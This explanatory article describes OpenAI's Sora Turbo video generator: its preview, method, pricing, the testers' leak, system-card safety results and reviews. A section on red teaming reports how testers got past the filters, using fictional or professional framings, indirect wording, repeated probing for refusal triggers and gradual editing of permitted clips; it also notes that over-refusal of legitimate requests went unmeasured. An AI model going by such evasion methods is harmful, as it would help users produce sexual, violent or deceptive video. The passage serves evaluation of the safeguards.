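# Sora Turbo: OpenAI's first public release of a video generator, December 2024

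## From the February 2024 preview to the December release

Sora Turbo was the first version of the video generator Sora that the public could use. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had previewed a slower version on 15 February 2024 and released Sora Turbo at sora.com on 9 December 2024. Subscribers typed a description, or supplied an image or clip, and got back up to twenty seconds of silent video. On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released a successor, Sora 2, which added sound and a social app. Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice at the top of OpenAI's launch post, *Sora is here* (2024).

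The February preview consisted of a web page of clips and a technical report. The page, *Creating video from text*, introduced a model that could turn a written prompt into up to a minute of video. It included about four dozen clips, such as a woman walking down a neon-lit Tokyo street and two pirate ships fighting inside a cup of coffee. OpenAI stated that every clip came straight from Sora without modification, but this assurance is limited because OpenAI chose the clips and did not say how many attempts each one took. The only outsiders who could try the model were red teamers (people who deliberately try to make a system produce what it should refuse) and some visual artists, designers and filmmakers.

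OpenAI was fairly open about the flaws. It said that a person might bite a cookie and leave no bite mark, and that a clip might swap left and right or ignore the camera path in the prompt. The Swedish edition of the page, *Skapa video från text*, pairs five of the clips with notes on what went wrong. A runner moves in a physically implausible way, wolf pups appear out of nowhere, and a plastic chair that archaeologists dig out of the desert fails to stay rigid. Other clips had faults too. A newsletter item, *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, pointed to the coffee-cup battle, where the rim of the cup rises out of the waves after the camera has moved past it.

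Outsiders had one small chance to choose the prompts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is slow enough to grab a snack*, Bloomberg gave OpenAI four prompts, and OpenAI returned two videos, saying its researchers lacked time for more. In one, a parrot flying through a Costa Rican jungle ends up as a monkey. OpenAI later described the February model in *Sora 2 is here* as "in many ways the GPT‑1 moment for video", a reference to the first and crudest of its GPT language models.

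### How Sora makes a video

OpenAI's technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), outlines the method but expressly leaves out the model and implementation details. The outline is still enough to follow how Sora turns a prompt into a video.

Raw video contains too many numbers to handle directly, so OpenAI first trained a separate network to compress it into a much smaller representation, reduced in space (fewer values per frame) and in time (fewer frames). Sora is trained on this compressed form and generates video in it. A decoder, trained alongside the compression network, turns the result back into pixels.

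Sora then cuts the compressed video into spacetime patches, small blocks that each cover part of the picture over a few frames. It processes patches much as GPT processes tokens, which are fragments of words. A still image counts as a video with one frame, so the same model can learn from both. Patches also let OpenAI train on videos without first cropping or trimming them to one standard size, such as four seconds at 256 by 256 pixels, as was common in the field. A comparison model that OpenAI trained on square crops sometimes produced videos with the subject only partly in view. The model trained on videos in their original shapes framed its subjects better.

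Sora is a diffusion model, which generates video by removing noise. During training, it receives patches that OpenAI has corrupted with random noise, along with a text description, and learns to predict the clean originals. To make a new video, it starts with a grid of pure-noise patches and cleans them up over many steps, guided by the user's text at each step. The size of the grid determines the clip's length and shape.

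The network that does the cleaning is a transformer, the architecture behind GPT, in which the processing of each token depends on the other tokens. Sora therefore works on many frames together instead of drawing them one after another. OpenAI credits this for its progress on the old problem of keeping a person or object the same after it has passed behind something or left the picture. In its report, OpenAI says Sora manages this "often, though not always", but gives no success rate. The evaluation is entirely qualitative and consists of sample clips, including a series in which the picture improves markedly with more computing power for training.

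This kind of training needs videos with good descriptions, but most videos have poor ones or none. OpenAI used a method from DALL·E 3, its image generator. It trained a captioning model to write highly detailed descriptions and used it to caption the whole training set. Because Sora learned from long captions, short prompts would have worked poorly, so a GPT model first expands the user's prompt into a longer description. OpenAI disclosed only broad categories of training videos. Its *Sora System Card* (2024), which accompanied the December release and covers the model's risks and safeguards, lists public datasets and web crawls, material from partners such as Shutterstock, and datasets that OpenAI built itself.

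Sora could also edit video using the same method. Given an existing clip in place of some of the noise, it could extend the clip forwards or backwards, restyle it to fit a new prompt, or create a gradual transition between two unrelated videos. OpenAI demonstrated these edits in a February report, and by December several of them were available as buttons in the product.

### How much faster Turbo was

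In the launch post, OpenAI called Turbo "significantly faster" than the February model but gave no figure and did not explain how it achieved the speedup. Generating a clip requires running a large transformer over all the patches many times, so fewer rounds of noise removal, a smaller network, tighter compression or more chips per request would each shorten the wait. It is not known which of these OpenAI used.

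Reports of the older model's speed vary widely. Bill Peebles, one of its researchers, told Bloomberg in February that a user could "definitely" fetch a snack while waiting. In March Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said a 20-second clip at 720p took a few minutes, as McKay reported in *Mira Murati Provides Insight into OpenAI's Sora AI Video Tool*. Patrick Cederberg, a filmmaker in the testing programme, said in fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (2024) that each render took 10 to 20 minutes, depending on the time of day and the demand on OpenAI's servers. Three-second clips took about as long as twenty-second ones, which suggests that much of his wait was queueing or fixed overhead. The Information, a technology news site, reported more than ten minutes of processing for a one-minute clip, and TechCrunch's *OpenAI's Sora video generator appears to have leaked* repeats that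 figure.

There is even less evidence of how fast Turbo is. In the system card's discussion of moderation, OpenAI remarks in passing that video generation "inherently takes a few seconds", but gives no resolution or clip length. Dividing a tester's ten-minute wait by this loose figure would not give a reliable speed-up.

The reason for wanting a faster model is much better documented. Murati said in March that Sora was "much, much more expensive" to run than DALL·E and that OpenAI hoped to bring it to a similar cost (Fortune, 2024). Kevin Weil, the company's chief product officer, later listed computing capacity, safety and model quality among the things holding Sora back. In autumn, The Information reported that OpenAI was working on an upgrade that would make longer and better clips in less time, with millions of hours of new high-resolution footage for training, according to The Decoder's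 *OpenAI's video AI Sora reportedly gets an upgrade*. If Turbo was that upgrade, it did not meet the aim of longer clips, since the released product was limited to 20 seconds and the February model had reached a minute.

### The artists' programme and the leak

Between the preview and the release, OpenAI had artists test Sora. According to OpenAI's system card, more than 300 users from over 60 countries made more than 500,000 requests in nine months, or roughly 1,600 each on average.

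Many requests produced clips that were never used, as two films show. Cederberg belongs to shy kids, a Toronto company that made *Air Head*, a short film about a man with a yellow balloon for a head. Three people made it in about two weeks. Testers could give Sora only text at that stage, and the balloon changed from shot to shot, so the team generated hundreds of clips. They worked at 480p because higher resolutions took too long, then enlarged the clips with other software. Cederberg guessed that they generated 300 times as much footage as they used. He warned that his maths was bad, and the ratio was probably wrong, since a film of a minute and a half would have required well over a thousand 20-second clips rather than hundreds. Paul Trillo kept a better count for a music video of nearly four minutes. He told fxguide, in *1st SORA music video, How SORA is evolving & guessing possible pricing*,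 that he had generated around 700 clips, some 230 minutes in all, and used about 55.

OpenAI changed the tool in response to such work. Trillo had to wait for a whole clip to render before he could judge it. Soon afterwards, testers received a preview that showed the first four frames of 8 or 32 candidate clips. The artists also complained that a visible watermark interfered with their work, and OpenAI cites this as a reason for letting paying users download videos without one.

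On 26 November 2024, less than two weeks before the release, some of the testers, calling themselves "Sora PR Puppets", put up a page in protest on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anyone could type a prompt there and receive a clip of up to ten seconds at up to 1080p. The page used the testers' credentials to pass each request to OpenAI's servers. The group had therefore leaked access to Sora, but not its code or weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), as Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*. After about three hours, OpenAI suspended access for all the artists testing Sora.

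In the open letter *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had invited them as "early testers, red teamers and creative partners" but was using them for "art washing", to persuade the world that Sora was good for artists. They argued that hundreds of people were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company worth $150 billion, while a competition would reward only a few with a screening of their films. OpenAI also had to approve every video before a tester could share it. The signatories said they did not object to AI as an artistic tool, and that they probably would not have got into the programme if they had.

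An OpenAI spokesperson replied that participation was voluntary, "with no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool", and that the company had given artists free access and would continue to support them through grants and events. The two accounts are compatible on these points, since neither side claimed that OpenAI paid for testing or forced anyone to test. OpenAI's press statement did not address the more serious complaint, about prior approval, which bears on whether the public had been seeing a fair sample of Sora's output.

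The Decoder reported in *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) that Tibor Blaho, a developer who read the code of the page used in the leak, had concluded that it was probably running a variant that OpenAI called "turbo". OpenAI released the product as Sora Turbo in December.

### Launch day

The product that opened on 9 December could make videos of up to 20 seconds at up to 1080p, in widescreen, vertical or square format. OpenAI had built an editor around the model. Its storyboard let users set what should happen at each point on a timeline. Remix changed a finished clip to follow a new instruction, at one of three strengths (subtle, light or strong), and KrASIA showed it turning mammoths in a desert into robots. Recut kept the good part of a clip and extended it into a new video, loop made a clip repeat seamlessly, and blend merged two scenes. A public feed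 showed other people's videos, and each came with the exact prompt used to make it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's Sora video generation AI model arrives globally later today*.

The programmer Simon Willison thought the editor was the most important part of Sora. His first prompt asked for a pelican on a bicycle, and halfway through the clip the pelican morphed so that it was riding in the opposite direction. Willison (2024), in *Sora*, treated this as a minor flaw in a tool whose users were supposed to keep reworking their clips.

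Sora Turbo was included in two existing subscriptions, ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month and ChatGPT Pro at $200. Only Pro offered the advertised maximums of 1080p and 20 seconds, so most subscribers could not use them. Plus allowed clips of up to five seconds at 720p, its highest resolution; Nerds Chalk's *OpenAI Finally Releases Sora, Its AI Video Generation Tool* gives a limit of ten seconds at 480p.

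Each clip used credits, of which Plus included 1,000 a month and Pro 10,000. At the credit prices listed in *OpenAI reveals new video generator Sora Turbo* (2024), the Plus allowance was too small for 50 videos at 720p. This is easy to misread in BGR's *OpenAI Finally Releases AI Video Generator Sora To The Public*, which summed up the plan as up to 50 videos, 720p and five seconds. Dividing the monthly credits by the listed prices gives the following.

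| Resolution | Credits per clip | Clips a month on Plus | Clips a month on Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480p | 20 to 150 | at most 50 | 66 to 500 |
| 720p | 30 to 540 | at most 33 | 18 to 333 |
| 1080p | 100 to 2,000 | not available | 5 to 100 |

The advertised 50 and 500 videos therefore apply only to the 480p clips that use the fewest credits. A Pro subscriber could make only five of the 1080p videos that use the most credits before running out. After that, Pro still offered unlimited "relaxed" videos, which Plus did not. TechRadar's *Sora AI video generation is here and it's so good* describes these as the same thing with a longer wait. For subscribers willing to wait, this option was probably worth more than the credits.

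OpenAI limited Sora to adults and at first excluded its Team, Enterprise and Edu plans. Team accounts received 1,000 credits on 19 December, according to grandell1234's post *Sora Credits for ChatGPT Team Subscriptions* (2024). OpenAI also withheld Sora from most of Europe and let only a small group of testers upload pictures of people.

Many who qualified could not get in. Within hours, OpenAI had stopped creating new accounts, citing heavy traffic in a notice that Associated Press quoted in *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that sign-ups would go on and off and that generation would be slow for a while. He then wrote that OpenAI had "significantly underestimated demand". Lokmat Times' *Sora* (2024) reproduced the posts. Two days after the launch, VentureBeat found account creation still closed.

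Capacity ran short again in spring 2025 because of heavy demand for ChatGPT's new image generator. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI disables Sora video generation as user surge overwhelms servers* that OpenAI had stopped offering video to new Sora users. In early April, OpenAI told new Plus subscribers to expect to wait weeks. It lifted the pause on 29 April, according to its status page, *New users may experience temporary delays in video generation capabilities* (2025).

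## What the system card tested and found

In the system card, OpenAI reports measurements for a tool that detects children, the filters against nudity, and a filter against deceptive election content. It also developed tests for violence and self-harm but gives no results for them.

### The training data

In the system card, OpenAI describes Sora's training data mostly in broad categories. It doesn't name the public datasets or websites it used, or give the number of videos, the hours of footage or the share from each source. Licensed material could therefore have made up most of the training set or very little of it. The only partner OpenAI names is Shutterstock, along with its stock-footage library Pond5. It describes a partnership on "building and delivering AI-generated images", so it is unclear what footage Shutterstock supplied. OpenAI also lists "human data", meaning feedback from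 AI trainers, red teamers and its own employees.

Before training, OpenAI filtered all the datasets to remove the most explicit and violent material and other sensitive content, such as some hate symbols. This extended the filtering it had used for DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. The system card does not report how much material the filters removed or missed. Those figures would have helped outsiders judge the later safeguards, because a model trained on little explicit footage is less likely to produce it, whatever the prompt.

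### What the red teamers found

In early 2024, red teamers tested a Sora model without the finished product's safeguards. From September to December, testers in nine countries worked on the product while OpenAI was still changing its filters, and tested more than 15,000 generations. OpenAI thanks 20 of them by name in the card, along with the company Scale AI. In the launch post, OpenAI described the testers as experts in areas such as disinformation, illegal content and safety.

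The testers used both plain and disguised requests to try to obtain sexual, violent, illegal and misleading videos and material about self-harm. Requests that used certain fictional or professional settings weakened the safeguards against sexual content until OpenAI added further safeguards. Indirect wording got past some checks, and testers who tried many times could work out which words led to a refusal.

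With the editing tools, a tester could pick the most worrying clip that the filters had allowed and keep developing it into something that no single prompt would produce. Testing also showed that OpenAI needed stronger filters to stop users from turning harmless uploads into sexual, violent or deepfake content.

OpenAI used these findings to adjust its prompt filters, lists of blocked terms and thresholds. OpenAI does not say how many of the 15,000 generations broke its rules, or which attacks still worked on 9 December. An overall success rate would have been hard to interpret because the filters kept changing, but OpenAI could have repeated the successful attacks on the final version and published the result. Testing continued into December, so OpenAI had little more than a week to act on the last findings.

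### From prompt to finished video

A request to Sora went through several layers of checks. OpenAI describes the layers separately and does not give the exact order of those that checked the prompt, but the general order is clear.

OpenAI compared every uploaded image or video with known child sexual abuse material, using software from Thorn, a child-protection organisation. It rejected confirmed matches and reported them to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. A second Thorn tool looked for abuse material that was not already known. OpenAI's own model checked images and text for people under 18. Sora blocked requests to animate pictures of real children. If only the text referred to a child, Sora could make the video, but under much stricter limits on sexual, violent and self-harm content.

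OpenAI checked the prompt text against lists of blocked terms and ran it through the moderation classifier it also offers to outside developers. A customised GPT model screened for harder cases, including deception and content belonging to third parties. It processed the prompt together with any upload, so it could catch a sentence that was harmless alone but a problem beside a particular picture. OpenAI could run these slower checks while the video was being generated, without making the user wait longer.

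The rewriting that expanded short prompts also served as a safeguard by removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects in generic terms. OpenAI added rewrites for prompts that asked for the style of a living artist. It seems to have run at least some filters on the rewritten text, since its evaluations applied classifiers to "transformed prompts".

After Sora made a video, further classifiers checked it for sexual content, minors, violence and misuse of a person's likeness, and could block it before the user saw it. The child-safety check scanned two frames a second, and the election check scanned one. Sampling saves computing power, but a classifier can miss something that appears only between sampled frames. If it judges each frame alone, it also cannot recognise a problem that depends on movement. OpenAI does not say whether its classifiers compared frames.

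After that, OpenAI relied on reports from users, automated monitoring and human review. It applied stricter filters to the videos in the public feeds.

### How well the under-18 classifier worked

OpenAI tested the under-18 classifier on 4,974 images. OpenAI's policy was to reject realistic children but allow animated, cartoon or sketched ones as long as the images were not sexual, so the classifier was supposed to flag only the realistic children. The table gives OpenAI's counts, the accuracy calculated from them and the accuracy OpenAI published.

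| Images | Number | Flagged as a child | Accuracy from the counts | Accuracy as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic children | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.86% | 97.86% |
| Realistic adults | 1,370 | 36 | 97.37% | 99.28% |
| Fictitious adults | 965 | 7 | 99.27% | 97.37% |
| Fictitious children | 1,050 | 323 | 69.24% | 69.24% |

OpenAI appears to have swapped the classifier's accuracies for realistic and fictitious adults. The classifier correctly passed 1,334 of the 1,370 realistic adults (97.37%) and 958 of the 965 fictitious adults (about 99.3%). The printed figure for realistic adults understates an error that matters to users with photographs of adults. It implies that the classifier mistook 0.7% of realistic adults for children, but the rate was 2.6%.

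The summary figures are correct. Recall, the share of realistic children that the classifier caught, was 1,555 out of 1,589, or 97.86%. Precision, the share of its flags that were right, was 1,555 out of 1,921, or 80.95%. Of the 366 false alarms, 323 were fictitious children. The classifier flagged almost a third of the cartoons and drawings of children that OpenAI's policy allowed, which is a cautious error and much less serious than missing a real child. Without the fictitious images, precision would have been about 97%.

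Precision could still be far lower in real use, because more than half of the realistic images in the test showed children. Suppose users upload 10,000 realistic pictures, of which 100 show children and the rest adults. At the measured rates, the classifier would flag about 98 of the pictures of children and about 260 (2.6%) of the 9,900 pictures of adults. Only 98 of the 358 flags would be correct, a precision of about 27%. Few users would have run into this in December 2024, since only a small pilot group could upload pictures of people.

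OpenAI also warned that age-prediction models can underestimate the age of people from some racial groups. If its classifier did this, it would wrongly turn away adults from those groups more often. OpenAI gave no results by race, and 36 wrongly flagged adults would be too few for a reliable comparison.

### The tests for nudity and election deception

For nudity and suggestive content, OpenAI used about 200 samples per category, all of which broke its rules. Input checks stopped 97.25% of them, and all the checks together stopped 97.59%. The output checks, which examine the finished video, therefore added almost nothing in this test, stopping less than one more sample in every 200. The smallest set that gives both percentages has 291 samples, of which eight got past the input checks and seven got past all the checks. If those were the true counts, the output checks stopped one of the eight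 samples that reached them.

Sora may have answered some of the seven prompts with harmless clips rather than explicit ones, and OpenAI does not say what the videos showed. The sample is also small, so the true share getting past the filters could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 5%.

These percentages, which OpenAI calls "accuracy", measure only the share of bad requests that the filters stopped, because every sample was a violation. A filter that refused everything would score 100%, so the test doesn't show how often Sora refused legitimate requests. Such refusals would affect filmmakers' work, and OpenAI wrote that artists would need more freedom on some sensitive subjects than it would give them in ChatGPT.

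OpenAI tested the election filter on about 500 synthetic prompts and reported 98.23% recall and 88.80% precision, so about one flag in nine was wrong. OpenAI does not say how many of the prompts were deceptive. The figures would fit, for example, if the filter caught 222 of 226 deceptive prompts and wrongly flagged 28 harmless ones. As with the under-18 classifier, precision would fall if deceptive requests were rarer in real use than in the test.

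A bigger weakness is that the election results rest on synthetic prompts alone. OpenAI's evaluations in general drew on requests from the artists' programme, attacks by red teamers and prompts written by GPT‑4. Someone planning to deceive voters may make a request look more innocent than the synthetic prompts.

OpenAI also used its evaluations to refine the safeguards and help set their thresholds, and it mentions no separate examples held back for a final test. Filters usually do better on the examples developers used to tune them than on new ones, so the published results may somewhat overstate how well the safeguards work. None of the results covers the gradual editing that red teamers had used to get around the filters, and OpenAI published no success rate for its filter against the misuse of people's likenesses.

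### Prohibited content and misleading context

A video can deceive people without breaking any of OpenAI's rules. Three days after the release, Sam Gregory, executive director of the human rights organisation WITNESS, argued in *OpenAI's Sora Is Here* (2024) that OpenAI's red teaming had focused mainly on prohibited content, and less on videos that confuse or change the context of events. He noted that OpenAI had not invited WITNESS to take part.

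One of his examples was the style of shaky, handheld footage, which viewers tend to trust because it looks like something a bystander filmed. WITNESS had pointed this out to OpenAI before the release. OpenAI mentioned classifiers for misleading styles only in connection with elections, which Gregory called just one scenario for political mischief. He also worried that Sora could give a real event a false ending by continuing a real image forwards in time. He warned that protecting well-known public figures leaves out private individuals and minor officials, whom a model may not recognise as people to protect.

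OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that context can make a video harmful. For example, a protest scene might belong in a film but could also serve as disinformation if someone presented it as a current event. OpenAI concluded that it was "not practical nor advisable to prevent every form of contextually problematic content". Instead, it worked on showing where a video came from, with signed metadata, visible watermarks and an internal search tool. Gregory welcomed that work as an important start. He also thought Sora was still too poor at human movement to make particularly believable protest footage.

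OpenAI is right that a filter cannot check a caption added later, so the company could not have blocked such videos reliably. But it could have tested how well Sora makes them. Red teamers could, for example, have asked for bystander footage of invented events and shown it to viewers alongside real clips. The testers did look at misinformation, so Gregory's complaint is about emphasis. The published results support him, because the only one on deception concerns elections and measures whether a filter detects suspicious requests, not whether people believe the videos.

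### Persuasion and the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI had already promised to measure something similar in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), its policy on catastrophic risks. The framework covered four categories: cybersecurity, model autonomy, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI was to rate the risk in each category as low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards, and keep the ratings on a scorecard. It could release a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower.

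A low rating for persuasion meant that a model's content was about as convincing as a low-quality article. A medium rating meant it was about as convincing as typical human work, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source or a conversation with an average person. A high rating meant it was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and a critical rating meant it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

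In the Sora card, OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence of significant risk in the other three categories, which is plausible for a tool that only makes videos. It named persuasion as a possible risk, through impersonation, misinformation or social engineering (manipulating people into doing what an attacker wants), and listed safeguards such as blocking the likenesses of well-known public figures. It published no rating for persuasion, before or after those safeguards, and no experiment on whether Sora's videos changed people's beliefs. Under OpenAI's own rules, the release implied a rating of medium at most, but readers cannot check that from the card.

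The rating would have been difficult to work out, because OpenAI had defined its levels by comparison with articles, conversations and influential people, and it is not obvious how a silent 20-second clip compares with them. OpenAI noted that a clip's effect also depends on whether viewers think it is real. Researchers could test that by showing people the same clips with and without a label and asking what they believed afterwards.

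In April, four months after Sora Turbo, OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which no longer tracked persuasion. It also dropped the low and medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no part in its actual work. A tracked risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm meant death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

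OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of its problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would address them through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The damage threshold explains little of this change, since the 2023 version also referred to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to many people. OpenAI still included persuasion in that version, partly because a highly persuasive model "could dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes".

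Experts disagreed about the decision. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quoted Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that makes tools against manipulated media, who called it a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. A safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked to remain anonymous, found it reasonable, saying that persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than the risk of a model helping with a weapons attack or a cyberattack. His point about measurement is fair, and it may also explain the missing rating for Sora. It is a weaker reason to stop trying to measure persuasion, because OpenAI kept a separate list, for further research, of other capabilities that it could not yet measure rigorously, and did not include persuasion.

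OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet new laws in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference, among the risks it covers. It defines three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and describes OpenAI's approach to manipulation as "exploratory". OpenAI again favours monitoring after release over testing before it. When it announced the framework, OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

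OpenAI is now revising that framework too, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was doing so because its models were getting better at hacking and were difficult to control. The announcement does not mention persuasion.

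## How the released model compared with the preview and with rivals

The release let reviewers type their own prompts and see every result. Many found Sora's videos less impressive than the clips OpenAI had chosen for its February preview, though opinions in the first week varied widely.

### The first week's reviews

Marques Brownlee, a YouTube technology reviewer, had tried Sora before the launch. *Is OpenAI’s Sora Soaring AI Video to New Heights?* reports that objects in his videos disappeared and reappeared unexpectedly, but that Sora did better with abstract visuals, animated text and cartoon characters. Sora had particular trouble with legs, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Sora doesn’t feel like the game-changer it was supposed to be* describes front and rear legs swapping places mid-clip.

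Weatherbed (2024) tested the $20 Plus plan for The Verge in *Sora's AI video revolution is still a ways off*. A generated cat playing with yarn looked very realistic but briefly grew a second tail. When she asked for someone applying makeup, hands flailed everywhere, and her videos of people eating were "nightmarishly" bad. Adding detail to a prompt made the distortions worse, and the storyboard, which OpenAI designed for detailed instructions, gave the poorest results. She admired the light and reflections, and the way patterns on fur and fabric held steady during fast movement. Even so, she considered none of the videos Sora generated from scratch usable.

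Weatherbed still preferred Sora to Runway, one of the best-known rivals. She found that Sora made more realistic videos with far fewer distortions when both were given identical prompts. She doesn't say how many prompts she compared, so this is one reviewer's impression, but using the same prompts made her comparison fairer than many others that week.

Filmmakers disagreed too. VentureBeat's *Not there yet* quotes a creator called Umesh, who tried four times and failed to get Sora to do what the Chinese generator Hailuo had done easily. It also describes a four-minute documentary-style film about cavemen, made with Sora, as incredibly realistic. Part of the disagreement probably arose because people were judging different things, since a finished film contains only the clips its maker kept. An artist who had tested Sora before the release wrote in Domus' *We tested Sora, the AI that creates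 videos with ChatGPT* (2024) that it was among the most advanced tools he had used, but that memorable results took skill and trial and error. TechRadar's *This is too easy* called Sora "stunning", though its reviewer had made only a handful of clips before the servers reached capacity.

The reviews also give the best public figures for Turbo's speed. Weatherbed generally waited less than 30 seconds, even for ten-second clips, while Brownlee waited several minutes for 20 seconds at 1080p. These times are consistent, since Brownlee's clip had about ten times as many pixels as a ten-second clip at 480p. With the preview, Cederberg, of *Air Head*, had waited at least ten minutes even for three-second clips. The wait for short, low-resolution clips had therefore fallen by a factor of at least 20, though OpenAI may have achieved some of this with extra chips or shorter queues.

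### Why gymnastics went wrong

The strangest failures of the first week were videos of gymnasts. In one viral clip, described in Digital Camera World's *Horrifying yet hilarious viral gymnastics video*, the athlete's head seems to reattach to a different part of her body, and her arms and legs look interchangeable. The clip was still better than its maker's earlier attempts with Luma, another generator, in which the gymnast teleported and changed outfits. Deedy Das, a venture capitalist who posted several such videos, called gymnastics "the Turing test for AI video", according to Al-Sibai's *OpenAI’s Super-Hyped Sora Goes Absolutely Freakshow*.

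Acrobatics are difficult for several reasons. A somersault takes a little under a second, so at 30 frames a second the body turns roughly 15 degrees between frames. Limbs blur, cross and hide one another. The method OpenAI has described doesn't give Sora a skeleton that would keep an arm attached to its shoulder; the model learns only which patches of video tend to go together. When a blurred limb comes out from behind another, an arm and a leg may both be plausible continuations. Tom's Guide's *A year later, I tried to re-create the 'nightmare fuel' AI video* also attributes the difficulty to two-dimensional training data, which lacks depth information. Upside-down bodies are probably rare in that data too.

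When OpenAI released Sora 2, it offered a further explanation, writing that earlier video models were "overoptimistic" and would deform reality to carry out a prompt. For example, if a basketball player missed a shot, the ball might teleport to the hoop. Such a model would bend a gymnast's body to complete the flip rather than show her falling.

The day after the February preview, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of current AI methods, pointed to a man in one of OpenAI's clips who walks behind another man and vanishes. This violates object permanence, the principle that things continue to exist when out of sight. Marcus wrote that babies have some grasp of it by four or five months, while Sora was "never really getting it" despite enormous amounts of data. He argued that more data would not solve the problem, because developers cannot build in a rule such as "don't invent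 or eliminate objects" and guarantee that the model will follow it. When Turbo came out, he cited a report of Brownlee's review as confirmation.

In its Sora 2 announcement, by contrast, OpenAI counted object permanence among the simple behaviours that had emerged in the original Sora when OpenAI trained it with more computing power. The company said Sora 2 could generate Olympic gymnastics routines and show a missed basketball shot bouncing off the backboard. Romero (2024), in *OpenAI Sora Turbo*, also advised patience, since GPT‑1 had been unremarkable compared with GPT‑4.

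Marcus's point about guarantees has proved more accurate than his prediction about data. Newer models still make such mistakes, though fewer. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from scale, because OpenAI did not publish a breakdown of what changed between the two models.

### Was Turbo worse than the February model?

OpenAI published no side-by-side test of Turbo and the model it had previewed. In its launch post, it compared only their speed. In response to the mixed reviews, an OpenAI spokesperson sent VentureBeat a list of Turbo's weaknesses. According to the list, the model still had faults that OpenAI had admitted in February, ten months earlier, such as showing a cookie with no bite mark after someone bites it.

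Romero thought Turbo might be worse than the previous version. He reported that some early testers who had used both were angry about what OpenAI might have given up for speed. Such a loss is plausible. OpenAI could, for example, have sped Sora up by removing noise in fewer steps, which can make the result less detailed or less stable. But the testers' complaints are weak evidence without matching clips from both versions.

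There is better evidence that OpenAI's selection of clips had made the February model look more reliable than it was. Before the release, the Financial Times asked executives in advertising, animation and real estate to write prompts for Sora. OpenAI altered some of the prompts before sending back the clips, and said this produced better videos. The artists' films were selective too, and OpenAI's *Sora first impressions* notes that the artists had edited them. Trillo had used only about one clip in 13. A reviewer with the same success rate who made ten clips would have a roughly 45% chance of getting none that was good enough, even if the model had not changed.

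Brownlee's tests allow a rare comparison of the two versions, because OpenAI had also run three prompts for him in February. One of the resulting videos showed a dog walking across a parking lot. PetaPixel's *Marques Brownlee Tries Out OpenAI’s Video Generator Sora and Shares His Thoughts* (2024) describes errors in it but still calls it very impressive. Sora's difficulty with walking therefore predates Turbo.

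Expectations had also risen since February, and a video that amazed viewers then could look ordinary by December. During 2024, Runway, Adobe, Meta and China's Kuaishou, the maker of Kling, all showed or released new video models. Digital Trends thought many of the competing tools offered better clips than OpenAI had promised.

OpenAI could have separated these explanations by running the same prompts many times on both models and showing people all the results without labels. If viewers had preferred the older model's videos, the speedup would probably have reduced quality. If they had seen no difference, the disappointment would have come from selection or higher expectations. Outsiders had no access to the February model, but they could have run its published prompts dozens of times on Turbo. If the best results had matched the preview, selection alone could have explained the gap. Testing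 the effect of rivals would have required showing the same Sora clips to people who had seen the newer competitors and to people who had not. OpenAI has since closed Sora, so outsiders can no longer run these tests. On the existing evidence, selection explains much of the disappointment, and a loss of quality is possible but unproven.

### Google DeepMind's comparison with Veo 2

A week after the release, Google DeepMind announced Veo 2, its video generator, along with a comparison against four rivals. Raters judged videos made from 1,003 prompts in MovieGenBench, a test set that Meta had released. Meyer (2024) reports in *Google DeepMind’s new Veo 2 AI video generator trounces OpenAI’s Sora* that they preferred Veo 2 to Sora Turbo in 59% of the ratings and Sora Turbo in 27%, which leaves about 14% with no preference. Excluding ties, Veo 2 won about 69% of the time. The results for following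 the prompt were similar. Kling 1.5 did better than Sora Turbo against Veo 2, which won slightly under 50% of those ratings.

Veo 2's margin over Sora is too large to be a fluke, but Google DeepMind, a competitor, ran the test. It doesn't say who the raters were, how many of them judged each pair or whether it used the first video each model produced. Google DeepMind's *Veo 2* page lists the clips as eight seconds long for Veo 2 and five for Sora, although The Decoder's *Google's Veo 2 outperforms OpenAI's Sora Turbo* described them all as eight seconds long. Raters saw each clip in full. The extra three seconds gave Veo 2 more time to complete the action in the prompt but also more time to make mistakes, so it is hard to know which model benefited.

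All the videos were at 720p, the highest resolution Sora offered on the $20 plan. The test did not cover the longer, sharper videos on the Pro plan or the 4K output that Google advertised for Veo 2.

Few people could check Google's result at first because Veo 2 had a waiting list, as Axios' *OpenAI, Google and Runway race to generate AI video* (2025) pointed out. Independent support came on 26 February 2025 from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its Video Arena rates models by having people choose between videos made from the same prompt. CGWORLD (2025) reported that Veo 2 had overtaken Sora and Kling 1.5 Pro to take first place. But Sora was still among the top three more than two months after its release, which is hard to reconcile with the harshest reviews.

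### What an independent benchmark found

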